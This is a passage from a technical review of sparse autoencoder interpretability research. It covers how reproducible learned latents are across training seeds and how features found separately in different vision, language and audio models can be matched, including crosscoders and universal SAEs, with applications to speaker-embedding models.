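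*HiPACE* (2026) uses the term for the reverse case, in which one parent latent replaces several children, and works out when that is cheaper. Suppose k children are active, each active latent costs λ, and omitting one child's own detail adds α² to the loss. Separate latents cost kλ and a single parent costs λ + kα², so the parent is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

Doubling the length of every embedding quadruples α². So with the same λ, an SAE could learn a parent latent for one speaker model and its children for another only because the second model's embeddings are longer. Scaling both sets of embeddings to the same average length would remove this difference.

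### How many latents survive a new seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. All runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. That threshold is far above chance, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,000 unrelated directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

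Two SAEs on Pythia shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being missing from each new SAE, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Some latents are therefore much more reproducible than others, and those that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs.

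Latents without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. Someone who labelled only the other SAE's latents would have missed the first one.

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell when SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, partly because longer training tends to increase absorption. SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on activity agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

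In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ordering on GPT-2, but also found that the extra stability has a drawback. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. JumpReLU, in the table below, gives each latent its own learned threshold.

| SAE type | Latents active | Variance captured | Stable | Unstable |
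|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is the most reproducible and the least accurate. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent than ReLU. Paulo and Belrose have suggested that part of this conflict comes from different numbers of dead latents, which never fire, according to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). A dead latent is unlikely to point in the same direction in two runs, so a ReLU SAE with many of them would look inconsistent even if its working latents matched.

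### Unstable latents can share a stable subspace

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They estimated how likely each latent i is to reappear:

pᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose cosine with i is at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones.

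The individual directions changed from run to run, but the space they spanned changed much less. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents captured a second SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show how SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different latents. The dataset had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty had unrelated directions, while the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can span one plane, so each run found the plane but divided it differently.

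Graded voice qualities such as brightness and breathiness may behave this way too. If so, comparing subspaces would reveal agreement that matching individual latents would miss. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their experiment does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Crowded latents are more likely to reappear

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run, because training many SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each value of k. They counted a latent as stable if the SAEs from both other seeds had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

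About 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. The vectors have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents can reconstruct them in many different ways. The 200-latent TitaNet SAE allows 20 active latents for 192 dimensions, a ratio close to that of the k = 64 runs. This is mildly encouraging, but nobody knows whether the ratio predicts stability in speaker embeddings.

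Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions of the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for alternatives. They measured neighbour crowding as the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. At k = 64, crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, which means that a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 81.6% of the time. Firing frequency gave an AUROC of 0.610, and six statistics together gave 0.869.

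A crowded latent could pass the test by matching the wrong neighbour, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents fired on the same tokens. The matched latents' activations had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The researchers also rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys its correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance.

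A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, close to the 0.852 scored by one fitted on Pythia 160M itself. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, but 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. A speaker model would probably need at least the same rescaling. All the runs used the text in the same order, so the stable shares may be higher than they would be if the order had varied.

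### Archetypal SAEs, a disputed remedy

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries more reproducible by tying them to the data. They grouped the vectors of a vision model into clusters and required every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres,

D = WC

where the rows of C are the centres and each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.927 for the relaxed version, 0.542 for TopK and 0.710 for a ReLU SAE. The relaxed version captured 89.3% of the variance, almost the same as TopK's 89.5%.

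Brzozowski and Chung argue that the starting point produced this result. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training, whereas the ordinary SAEs began from different random directions. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the archetypal method, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same fixed start. The table shows the distance between two runs, which is 1 minus the average cosine of matched directions.

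| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, fixed start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, fixed start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The fixed start alone gave more agreement than the archetypal method. When both methods started at random on Pythia, the distance after 50 million tokens was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK. The vision test used only pictures of rabbits, and Brzozowski and Chung did not try other settings, so the archetypal method could still help elsewhere. But the high stability that Fel and colleagues report is not good evidence that independent runs converge.

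Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosines can exaggerate agreement when all vectors share a large average component. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between DINOv2 cluster centres from 0.298 to about zero. Anyone who compares dictionaries of speaker embeddings by cosine should subtract the mean first.

### Latents from random networks

Reproducibility is also a useful check because latents from untrained networks can get labels as convincing as those from trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict where the latent fired. Scores for Pythia models with random weights came closest to those for trained models at the larger sizes. In a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time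 it appeared, the predictions fell to near chance. Good labels therefore seem to depend on structure in the text, which Heap and colleagues speculate random networks largely preserve.

In random networks, most latents fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Stability separated trained from random networks more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that reappeared across seeds collapsed, although many latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. A laughter latent that reappears with every seed in a trained audio model would therefore be better evidence than one with a convincing label from a single run.

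### A useful decomposition or an imperfect instrument?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's vectors rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, whether TitaNet's latents also appear in ECAPA-TDNN depends on the SAEs as well as on the two speaker models.

Song and colleagues think better training can recover stable features, and they cite uniqueness theorems for sparse codes as support. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between runs. The most frequent latents averaged 0.96 and the rarest 0.51. Similar directions also had similar meanings. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, the closest pairs scored 8.3 out of 10 and the most distant pairs 1.7.

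The figures of 0.80 and 42% conflict less than they seem to. An average cosine includes partial similarity from poor matches, whereas Paulo and Belrose applied a threshold to both encoder and decoder. Lim and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.79 when 64% of latents were stable. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement.

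More training helps up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. They had more success collecting latents from many SAEs and initializing a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary one. SAEs can also be trained jointly across seeds.

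The evidence suggests that the answer depends on the kind of feature. Autoencoders trained from different seeds are all likely to recover common, distinct features such as Spanish speech, and Song and colleagues are probably right about these. For features that share a small subspace, there may be no single correct set of latents to recover, however long the training.

### Reading a cross-model score against its ceiling

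If two TitaNet SAEs cover 60% of each other, that agreement is the ceiling for a comparison with another model, and a score of 30% against ECAPA-TDNN is half of it. What the half means depends on which latents match. A TitaNet SAE with 1,000 latents might give these counts:

| Latents | Second TitaNet SAE | ECAPA-TDNN SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | match | match |
| 300 | match | no match |
| 400 | no match | no match |

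Here, the one-half figure applies only to the 600 latents that the second TitaNet SAE reproduced. The other 400 had no match even within TitaNet, so their absence from ECAPA-TDNN doesn't show whether the models differ. If the ECAPA-TDNN SAE captured every feature, the share of TitaNet's latents with a real counterpart could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Aparin and colleagues matched 180 of 6,144 latents from HuBERT's last layer with Whisper and 3,164 with a second HuBERT SAE, which gives a range of 3% to 51% by the same reasoning.

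The second model's SAE may miss features too. If TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN represented exactly the same features, but an SAE found each feature with a probability of 60% in TitaNet and 40% in ECAPA-TDNN, a second TitaNet SAE would match 60% of the first one's latents and an ECAPA-TDNN SAE would match 40%. Dividing 40% by TitaNet's ceiling of 60% gives 67%, which wrongly suggests that ECAPA-TDNN lacks a third of the features. Dividing by ECAPA-TDNN's own ceiling of 40% gives the correct answer, 100%. A study therefore needs SAEs trained from at least two seeds for each model. Without a second Whisper SAE, even the upper limit of 51% for HuBERT is uncertain.

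The ceiling must be measured on the same recordings and with the same matching rule as the cross-model score. Paulo and Belrose based their 30% and 42% on cosines between directions, so those figures can't serve as a ceiling for matches based on IoU. The SAEs must also be initialized independently. Two TitaNet SAEs that started from the same cluster centres would match too closely, and the inflated ceiling would make ECAPA-TDNN look more different from TitaNet than it is.

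For speaker models, the best solution is probably to train many SAEs, which should take little compute with 192-dimensional embeddings and a few hundred latents. Suppose a latent reappears in all 20 SAEs trained on TitaNet but in none of 20 trained on ECAPA-TDNN. If each ECAPA-TDNN SAE had a 50% chance of learning the feature, all 20 would miss it about once in a million times. Unlucky seeds would then be an implausible explanation, although the ECAPA-TDNN SAEs might still split the feature into several latents in every run. Repeating the test with smaller dictionaries would help rule that out.

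## Do separately found features match in vision and language models?

Researchers have been matching features between different image and text models for about ten years. The share of features with a counterpart ranges from about 1% to more than half, mainly because studies use different matching rules and some pairs of models have much more in common than others.

### Curve detectors and Rosetta Neurons

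The idea that different networks learn matching features is older than SAEs. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether different networks learn the same representations. According to Gurnee and colleagues' summary, the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same directions within them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak showed in 2021 that a linear map can join parts of two different networks with little loss in performance, which is consistent with that result.

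In 2020, Olah and colleagues hypothesized that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form in many different models. Curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to curves at a particular orientation, recur across vision models. So do high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail meets a smooth area. Lan and colleagues mention that researchers have also found high-low frequency detectors in the brains of mice. If the hypothesis held in general, researchers could build a catalogue of circuits, like a periodic table, and use it to look up the parts of each new model.

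But good examples don't show how common matches are. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) instead searched systematically for matches across eight vision models, including image classifiers, models trained without labels and image generators. A generator made 1,600 pictures, and the other models processed them. Each neuron has a map of where it is active in each picture, and the similarity of two neurons is the Pearson correlation between their maps across all pictures and positions.

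The search kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five nearest neighbours. The strictest version of this rule requires each to be the other's single nearest neighbour. In the earlier example, model A has one Spanish latent and model B has two, one for women and one for men. A's latent is the nearest neighbour of both B latents, but it is closer to the one for women, so the strictest version keeps that pair and drops the latent for men.

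A set of pictures typically yielded around 50 shared concepts, such as contours, noses and the colour red. The matches also worked for steering image generation. Adjusting a generated picture of a cat until its matched neurons agreed with those for a photograph of a dog gave the cat the dog's pose. Still, 50 is small for networks with thousands of neurons, and because the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, even unrelated models would produce some mutual neighbours.

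### More shared neurons in larger models, but a smaller share

In language models, too, few neurons match. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text to compare neurons across GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met their threshold for universality. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia 160M.

These universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each respond to a single property. For example, one fires if the previous token contains a comma, and another in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* found that such neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages. Setting their activations to zero significantly raised the model's prediction loss.

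Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive count in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applying the strict mutual-neighbour rule to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. The table shows their results for pairs of Pythia models that differ only in seed.

| Pythia model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
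|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The untrained networks give a baseline for accidental matches, which the 2023 search lacked. By this baseline, about a tenth of the matches in the smallest model could be accidental, compared with about 2% in the largest. Shuffling the inputs of one trained model gave a similar baseline of roughly 20 to 100 matches.

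In Pythia 160M, Dravid and colleagues found that 8.6% of neurons were shared, while Gurnee and colleagues found 1.3%. Most of that difference probably comes from their different rules for counting a neuron as shared, because two neurons can be each other's nearest neighbours without being strongly correlated.

Between different families of models, the number of matches R grew with the number of neurons N as

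R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

With α = 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to features competing for neurons. The most important features each take up almost a whole neuron, which makes them easy to match. Less important features share neurons in mixtures that differ from model to model, and their number grows faster than that of the important ones.

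Matched neurons can also be more precise than unmatched ones. Dravid and colleagues took a neuron in Pythia 6.9B that responds to the programming language JavaScript and has a counterpart in OPT, another family of language models. They used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages, and reached an F1 score of 0.98. A JavaScript neuron without a counterpart scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. This compares only two neurons, but it suggests that in audio, too, a feature that recurs in a second model may be a better candidate for labelling than one that doesn't.

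### Two one-layer transformers

If neurons are hard to match because they mix features, SAE latents should match better. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2023 with two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They trained a separate SAE on each model and matched each of the first model's 4,096 latents to the most similar latent in the second. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two models' neurons.

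They then checked whether latents that fire together also affect the model's output in the same way. In a one-layer model, each latent has a logit weight for every token, which is roughly how much the latent raises or lowers that token's chance of coming next. The two models' latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit weight correlation of only 0.23. In a more extreme case, two latents that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated.

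Both "pone" latents strongly promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation in citations. The disagreement comes from thousands of other tokens that were never likely to come next, so their weights hardly matter. The researchers therefore gave each latent a score at every position t in the text,

attribution(t) = f(t) × v(next token)

where f(t) is the latent's activation and v is its logit weight for the token that actually follows. Similarity in these scores agreed closely with similarity in activations. Latents that fired together had been useful for predicting the same tokens.

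Speaker models don't predict a next token, but one could run a similar check by removing the Spanish latent from each of two models, recording how the similarity scores change for the same few thousand pairs of recordings, and correlating the two lists of changes. As with the logit weights, it would make sense to give the most weight to pairs near the decision threshold, where a change in score can change the decision.

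The Anthropic test left open whether the latents without a close counterpart reflected differences between the transformers or only between the SAEs.

### Are matched latents arranged in the same way?

Lan and colleagues compared larger models and asked instead whether matching latents are arranged similarly in each model. For example, if the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close together in one model and "pain" is farther away, is the same true of their counterparts in the other model?

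In the revised 2025 version of their work, they proceed as follows:

1. They run the same text through both models, 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Google's Gemma models.
2. They pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
3. They discard pairs that they consider unreliable.
4. They write the decoder directions of the remaining n pairs as the rows of two matrices, X and Y, so that row 5 of each holds the two directions of pair 5.
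5. They score the similarity of X and Y, then score it again after pairing the rows at random.

The first score is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It begins by factoring each matrix,

X = U_X S_X V_Xᵀ and Y = U_Y S_Y V_Yᵀ

and keeping only the columns of U_X and U_Y that account for most of the variation. It then looks for the weights a and b that make U_X a and U_Y b correlate as strongly as possible over the n pairs, then for a second such combination unrelated to the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations.

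The second score, representational similarity analysis (RSA), uses distances. For every two latents i and j, it computes

D_ij(X) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

and the same for Y. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, so it is 1 if both models put the distances in the same order.

Neither score changes when one of the spaces rotates, but RSA is stricter. Suppose three latents in model A lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and model B has the same arrangement stretched horizontally by a factor of three.

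| Latents | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.24 | 3.61 |

The shortest distance in A is the second shortest in B, and the rank correlation falls to 0.5. Canonical correlations remain at 1 because a linear map can undo the stretch. High SVCCA with low RSA therefore means a linear map roughly converts one arrangement into the other but distorts the distances.

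That is what Lan and colleagues found. These are the scores for individual layers, with the share of pairs that survived filtering where they give one for the comparison:

| Models | SVCCA | RSA | SVCCA, random pairs | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.008 | about 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | 0.195 | 0.009 | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | – | – | 7% |

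The middle layers of two models usually resembled each other most. Groups of latents for related words also scored well. Between Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 pairs of emotion latents and 0.72 for 32 pairs of country latents, compared with about 0.15 when the same latents were paired at random. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, country latents scored 0.39, not significantly better than random pairing.

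Lan and colleagues formed these groups by checking each latent's top tokens against keyword lists, so the groups only roughly match their names. The emotion list included "free", which was among the top tokens of four of the 24 emotion latents in Pythia 70M and five in Pythia 160M. Some of the agreement may therefore be about individual words more than emotions.

### How much does the filtering help?

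Lan and colleagues usually kept 10% to 30% of the pairs. They dropped latents whose top tokens included punctuation, spaces or padding. They also dropped pairs that had no top token in common, pairs in which several latents shared a partner, and pairs with a correlation below 0.1.

Removing latents that share a partner can change the score a lot. Between layer 2 of Pythia 70M and layer 3 of Pythia 160M, it reduced the number of pairs from 7,788 to 3,152 and raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. This was an outlier, since the same step changed the score only slightly for most other layers and lowered it for some.

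Lan and colleagues tested the punctuation filter on two SAEs with different seeds, both trained on a one-layer model of children's stories. Dropping latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Dropping latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the gain did not come just from having fewer pairs. They suggest that a latent active on an exclamation mark may track something in the preceding words rather than the mark itself, such as a name in one model and food in the other.

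Filtering alone cannot produce a score of 0.70, because randomly pairing the remaining latents gives about 0.01. But requiring a common top token selects pairs that already agree on at least one word, and random pairing destroys that agreement. The result therefore shows that latents for the same words are arranged similarly in two models. It is much weaker evidence about the 70% to 90% of pairs that Lan and colleagues left out, and they say that many parts of the feature spaces do not match.

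The share of pairs kept, 10% to 30%, doesn't measure universality either, because the filtering can keep a pair with a correlation of 0.15 but removes a pair of excellent punctuation latents. The share therefore isn't comparable to the 3% of HuBERT latents with a counterpart in Whisper.

Measured similarity also depends on how well the SAEs are trained. Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, about 1% of the data used to train the public Pythia SAEs they used elsewhere. Only 2% to 4% of feature pairs from these SAEs passed the filters, and two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia 70M had an average SVCCA of only 0.376. If the SAEs in a comparison of speaker models are poorly trained, they could easily make the models look different when the real cause is a lack of training.

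### A Transformer and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison with a seed ceiling. It compares Pythia 160M, a Transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. A Transformer uses earlier tokens directly, while Mamba keeps a running summary of them. Both models were trained to predict the next token on the same text collection, with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

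Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the most correlated latent over a million tokens. They repeated the search with a second Pythia model and with a second set of SAEs trained on the first Pythia model.

| What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed | 0.81 |
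| Language model seed and SAE | 0.76 |
| Architecture, language model seed and SAE | 0.74 |

More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Retraining the SAE alone left the mean correlation 0.19 below a perfect score, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.02. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the two models when they compared neurons instead of latents.

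HuBERT and Whisper appear to match much less closely than Pythia and Mamba. On speech, HuBERT and Whisper had only 6% as many matches at the last layer as two HuBERT SAEs did, whereas the mean correlation between Pythia and Mamba was 91% of that between two Pythia SAEs. The two percentages measure different things, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap. Pythia and Mamba had the same training data and task, while HuBERT and Whisper shared neither, although both are Transformers. This makes it more plausible that HuBERT and Whisper match poorly because their data and objectives differ, which is the explanation Aparin and colleagues favour.

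Searching all layers may also matter. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, and the best match for a latent in Pythia's layer 4 was usually near Mamba's layer 8. Pairing layers by number, as the comparison of HuBERT with Whisper appears to have done, would have missed most of these matches.

Many of the best matches are simple features. Latents with correlations near 1 typically fire on a single token, such as a suffix or a digit. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each latent's complexity, and the complex ones matched less well. Two latents can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their correlation. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

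Complexity lowered the correlations between two Pythia models in the same way. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. For more than 60% of latents, the difference was close to zero. They caution that SAEs recover only some of a model's features, and that the rare, subtle features SAEs miss may be the ones that differ between architectures.

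### Using one model's SAE on another

A cheaper test skips the second SAE and applies the first model's SAE, unchanged, to the second model. This only makes sense if the two models have roughly the same coordinates, as a base model and a fine-tuned version of it often do. (Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task.)

The outcome depends heavily on the model. The table shows the results of applying a Mistral-7B SAE to a version of that model fine-tuned for mathematics, and a Gemma-2b SAE to a version fine-tuned for Python code. "Added loss" is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's own vectors.

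| Model that the SAE is applied to | Variance explained | Added loss | Mean cosine with base vectors | Mean correlation of latents with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.68 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2b, base | 0.97 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Gemma-2b, Python | −10.27 | 4.21 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Mistral's SAE still works after fine-tuning. Gemma's fails completely, with a negative value, which means that its reconstruction is worse than using the average vector for every token. The Python version of Gemma had an extra round of training because it started from the instruction-tuned model. Even so, about 10% of the sampled Gemma latents kept a correlation above 0.8.

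The cosine between the two models' vectors takes minutes to compute and was a good warning in both cases, but logit weights were not. Gemma's logit weights before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.95 with those after it. Both sets came from the same decoder directions, so the high correlation shows only that the model's output layer had hardly changed.

Even when the transfer fails, the features may largely survive instruction tuning but move to directions where the old SAE cannot detect them. The SVCCA score of 0.84 between Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version came from the same base model as the failed transfer, but at a different layer, without the Python training, and with a separate SAE for each version.

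Pluth and colleagues could run the same test in audio by applying their SAE for the telephone version of TitaNet to the original TitaNet and checking whether the Spanish latent still detects Spanish. Reusing an SAE directly between TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN would fail even if the two models shared every feature, because their coordinates are unrelated.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE features used for classification tasks, such as detecting toxic text, transfer from Gemma 2 2B to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They chose these models because no other public family had SAEs trained with identical settings across model sizes. Their F1 scores above 0.8 are for SAE-based classifiers in general, so they don't measure how much accuracy remains after transfer. As with the audio codecs, successful classification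 is weaker evidence of shared features than a match between individual latents.

### Audio models can hear the same thing at the same time

Matching features by activation requires both models to process the same inputs, position by position. In text models, the positions often don't line up because the tokenizers split the same sentence in different places. Lan et al. and Wang et al. avoided this by comparing only models with the same tokenizer, which rules out many interesting pairs.

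Dravid and colleagues handle tokenizers that split text differently by keeping only the boundaries the tokenizers share and averaging each neuron's activations between them. If one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the other splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", the only shared boundaries are the ends of the word, so each neuron gets one average for the whole word. This loses detail wherever the tokenizers disagree.

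Audio models take in the same waveform, so researchers can align their vectors by time. HuBERT and Whisper share a frame rate, and researchers can average or interpolate the vectors of models with other rates, much as Dravid and colleagues resample image maps to a common grid. Speaker models don't require this alignment, since each produces one vector per recording.

The drawback is that each recording gives only one data point. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for Pythia, about the length of a short book, but getting as many data points for a speaker model takes 30,000 recordings. A latent that fires on 0.1% of those recordings would be active in only 30.

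Tokens also make features easier to match in language models. Every occurrence of a token enters a language model as the same vector, so two models can easily develop nearly identical latents for it. Many of the best matches between Pythia and Mamba are of this kind. No two recordings of an "m" or a laugh are identical, so match rates are probably lower for audio models than for language models, even between models with the same training data.

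Neuron matching may also be worth trying on HuBERT and Whisper. Both have the kind of layer whose neurons Gurnee and colleagues and Dravid and colleagues compared, and the method needs no SAE, so SAE seeds could not affect the result. It would probably find only a small share of the common features. SAEs remain the better tool for the final embedding of TitaNet or ECAPA-TDNN, where single coordinates have no special meaning. Two speaker models trained on VoxCeleb to tell the same celebrities apart would share their data and task, as Pythia and Mamba do, so they are likely to come closer to their seed ceiling than HuBERT and Whisper did.

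## Can one dictionary serve several models?

Most of the comparisons so far used a separate SAE for each model and paired the latents afterwards, so differences between the SAEs were mixed up with differences between the models. The alternative is a shared dictionary, a single set of latents trained jointly on several models. Latent 40 is then the same latent in every model, so a researcher has to label it only once. But joint training also pushes the latents to agree across models, which makes any agreement harder to interpret.

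An ordinary SAE trained on a mixture of several models' vectors would not work well, because the models' coordinates are unrelated. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that when an SAE trained on one language model was applied to a copy trained from another seed, it reconstructed the copy's vectors less accurately than using their average would. Most shared dictionaries therefore have a separate encoder and decoder for each model. These dictionaries differ in which models' vectors determine the activations, how the active latents are chosen and which vectors the decoders must reconstruct.

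### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as preliminary work. It adds up the encoder outputs of all the models. For two models A and B, *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the following form:

f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A f + g_A

x̂_B = D_B f + g_B

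Both decoders use the same activations f, so a latent cannot be active for A and inactive for B on the same input. The latent can differ between the models only in its decoder direction. If that direction is long in D_A and nearly zero in length in D_B, the latent helps reconstruct only A's vectors.

Researchers mainly use crosscoders to find what fine-tuning changed in a model, so they look for latents that belong to only one version. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these latents tend to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace problems of this kind to how crosscoders enforce sparsity in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. So when a latent seems to be missing from one model, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

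A crosscoder also needs vectors from all its models. Suppose models A and B each contribute 0.8 to a latent and the offset b is −1. The latent's activation is 0.6 with both models, but with A alone the sum is −0.2 and ReLU sets it to zero.

### Universal SAEs

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, compute the activations from one model at a time. At each training step they pick a model i at random, encode its vectors and use the result to reconstruct the vectors of every model j, including i itself:

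zᵢ = TopK(Eᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ))

L = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Dⱼzᵢ‖

Researchers trained 6,144 latents on the last layers of three vision models: DINOv2, trained on images without labels; SigLIP, trained on images with captions; and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images. The latents computed from any one model explained part of the variance in each of the others.

To measure how evenly the models use a latent, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often it fires in each model and compute

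entropy = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where M is the number of models and pᵢ is model i's share of the firings. The result is 1 if all three models account for equal shares, 0.63 if only two do, and 0 if the latent fires in a single model. More than 1,000 latents were at or near 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6.

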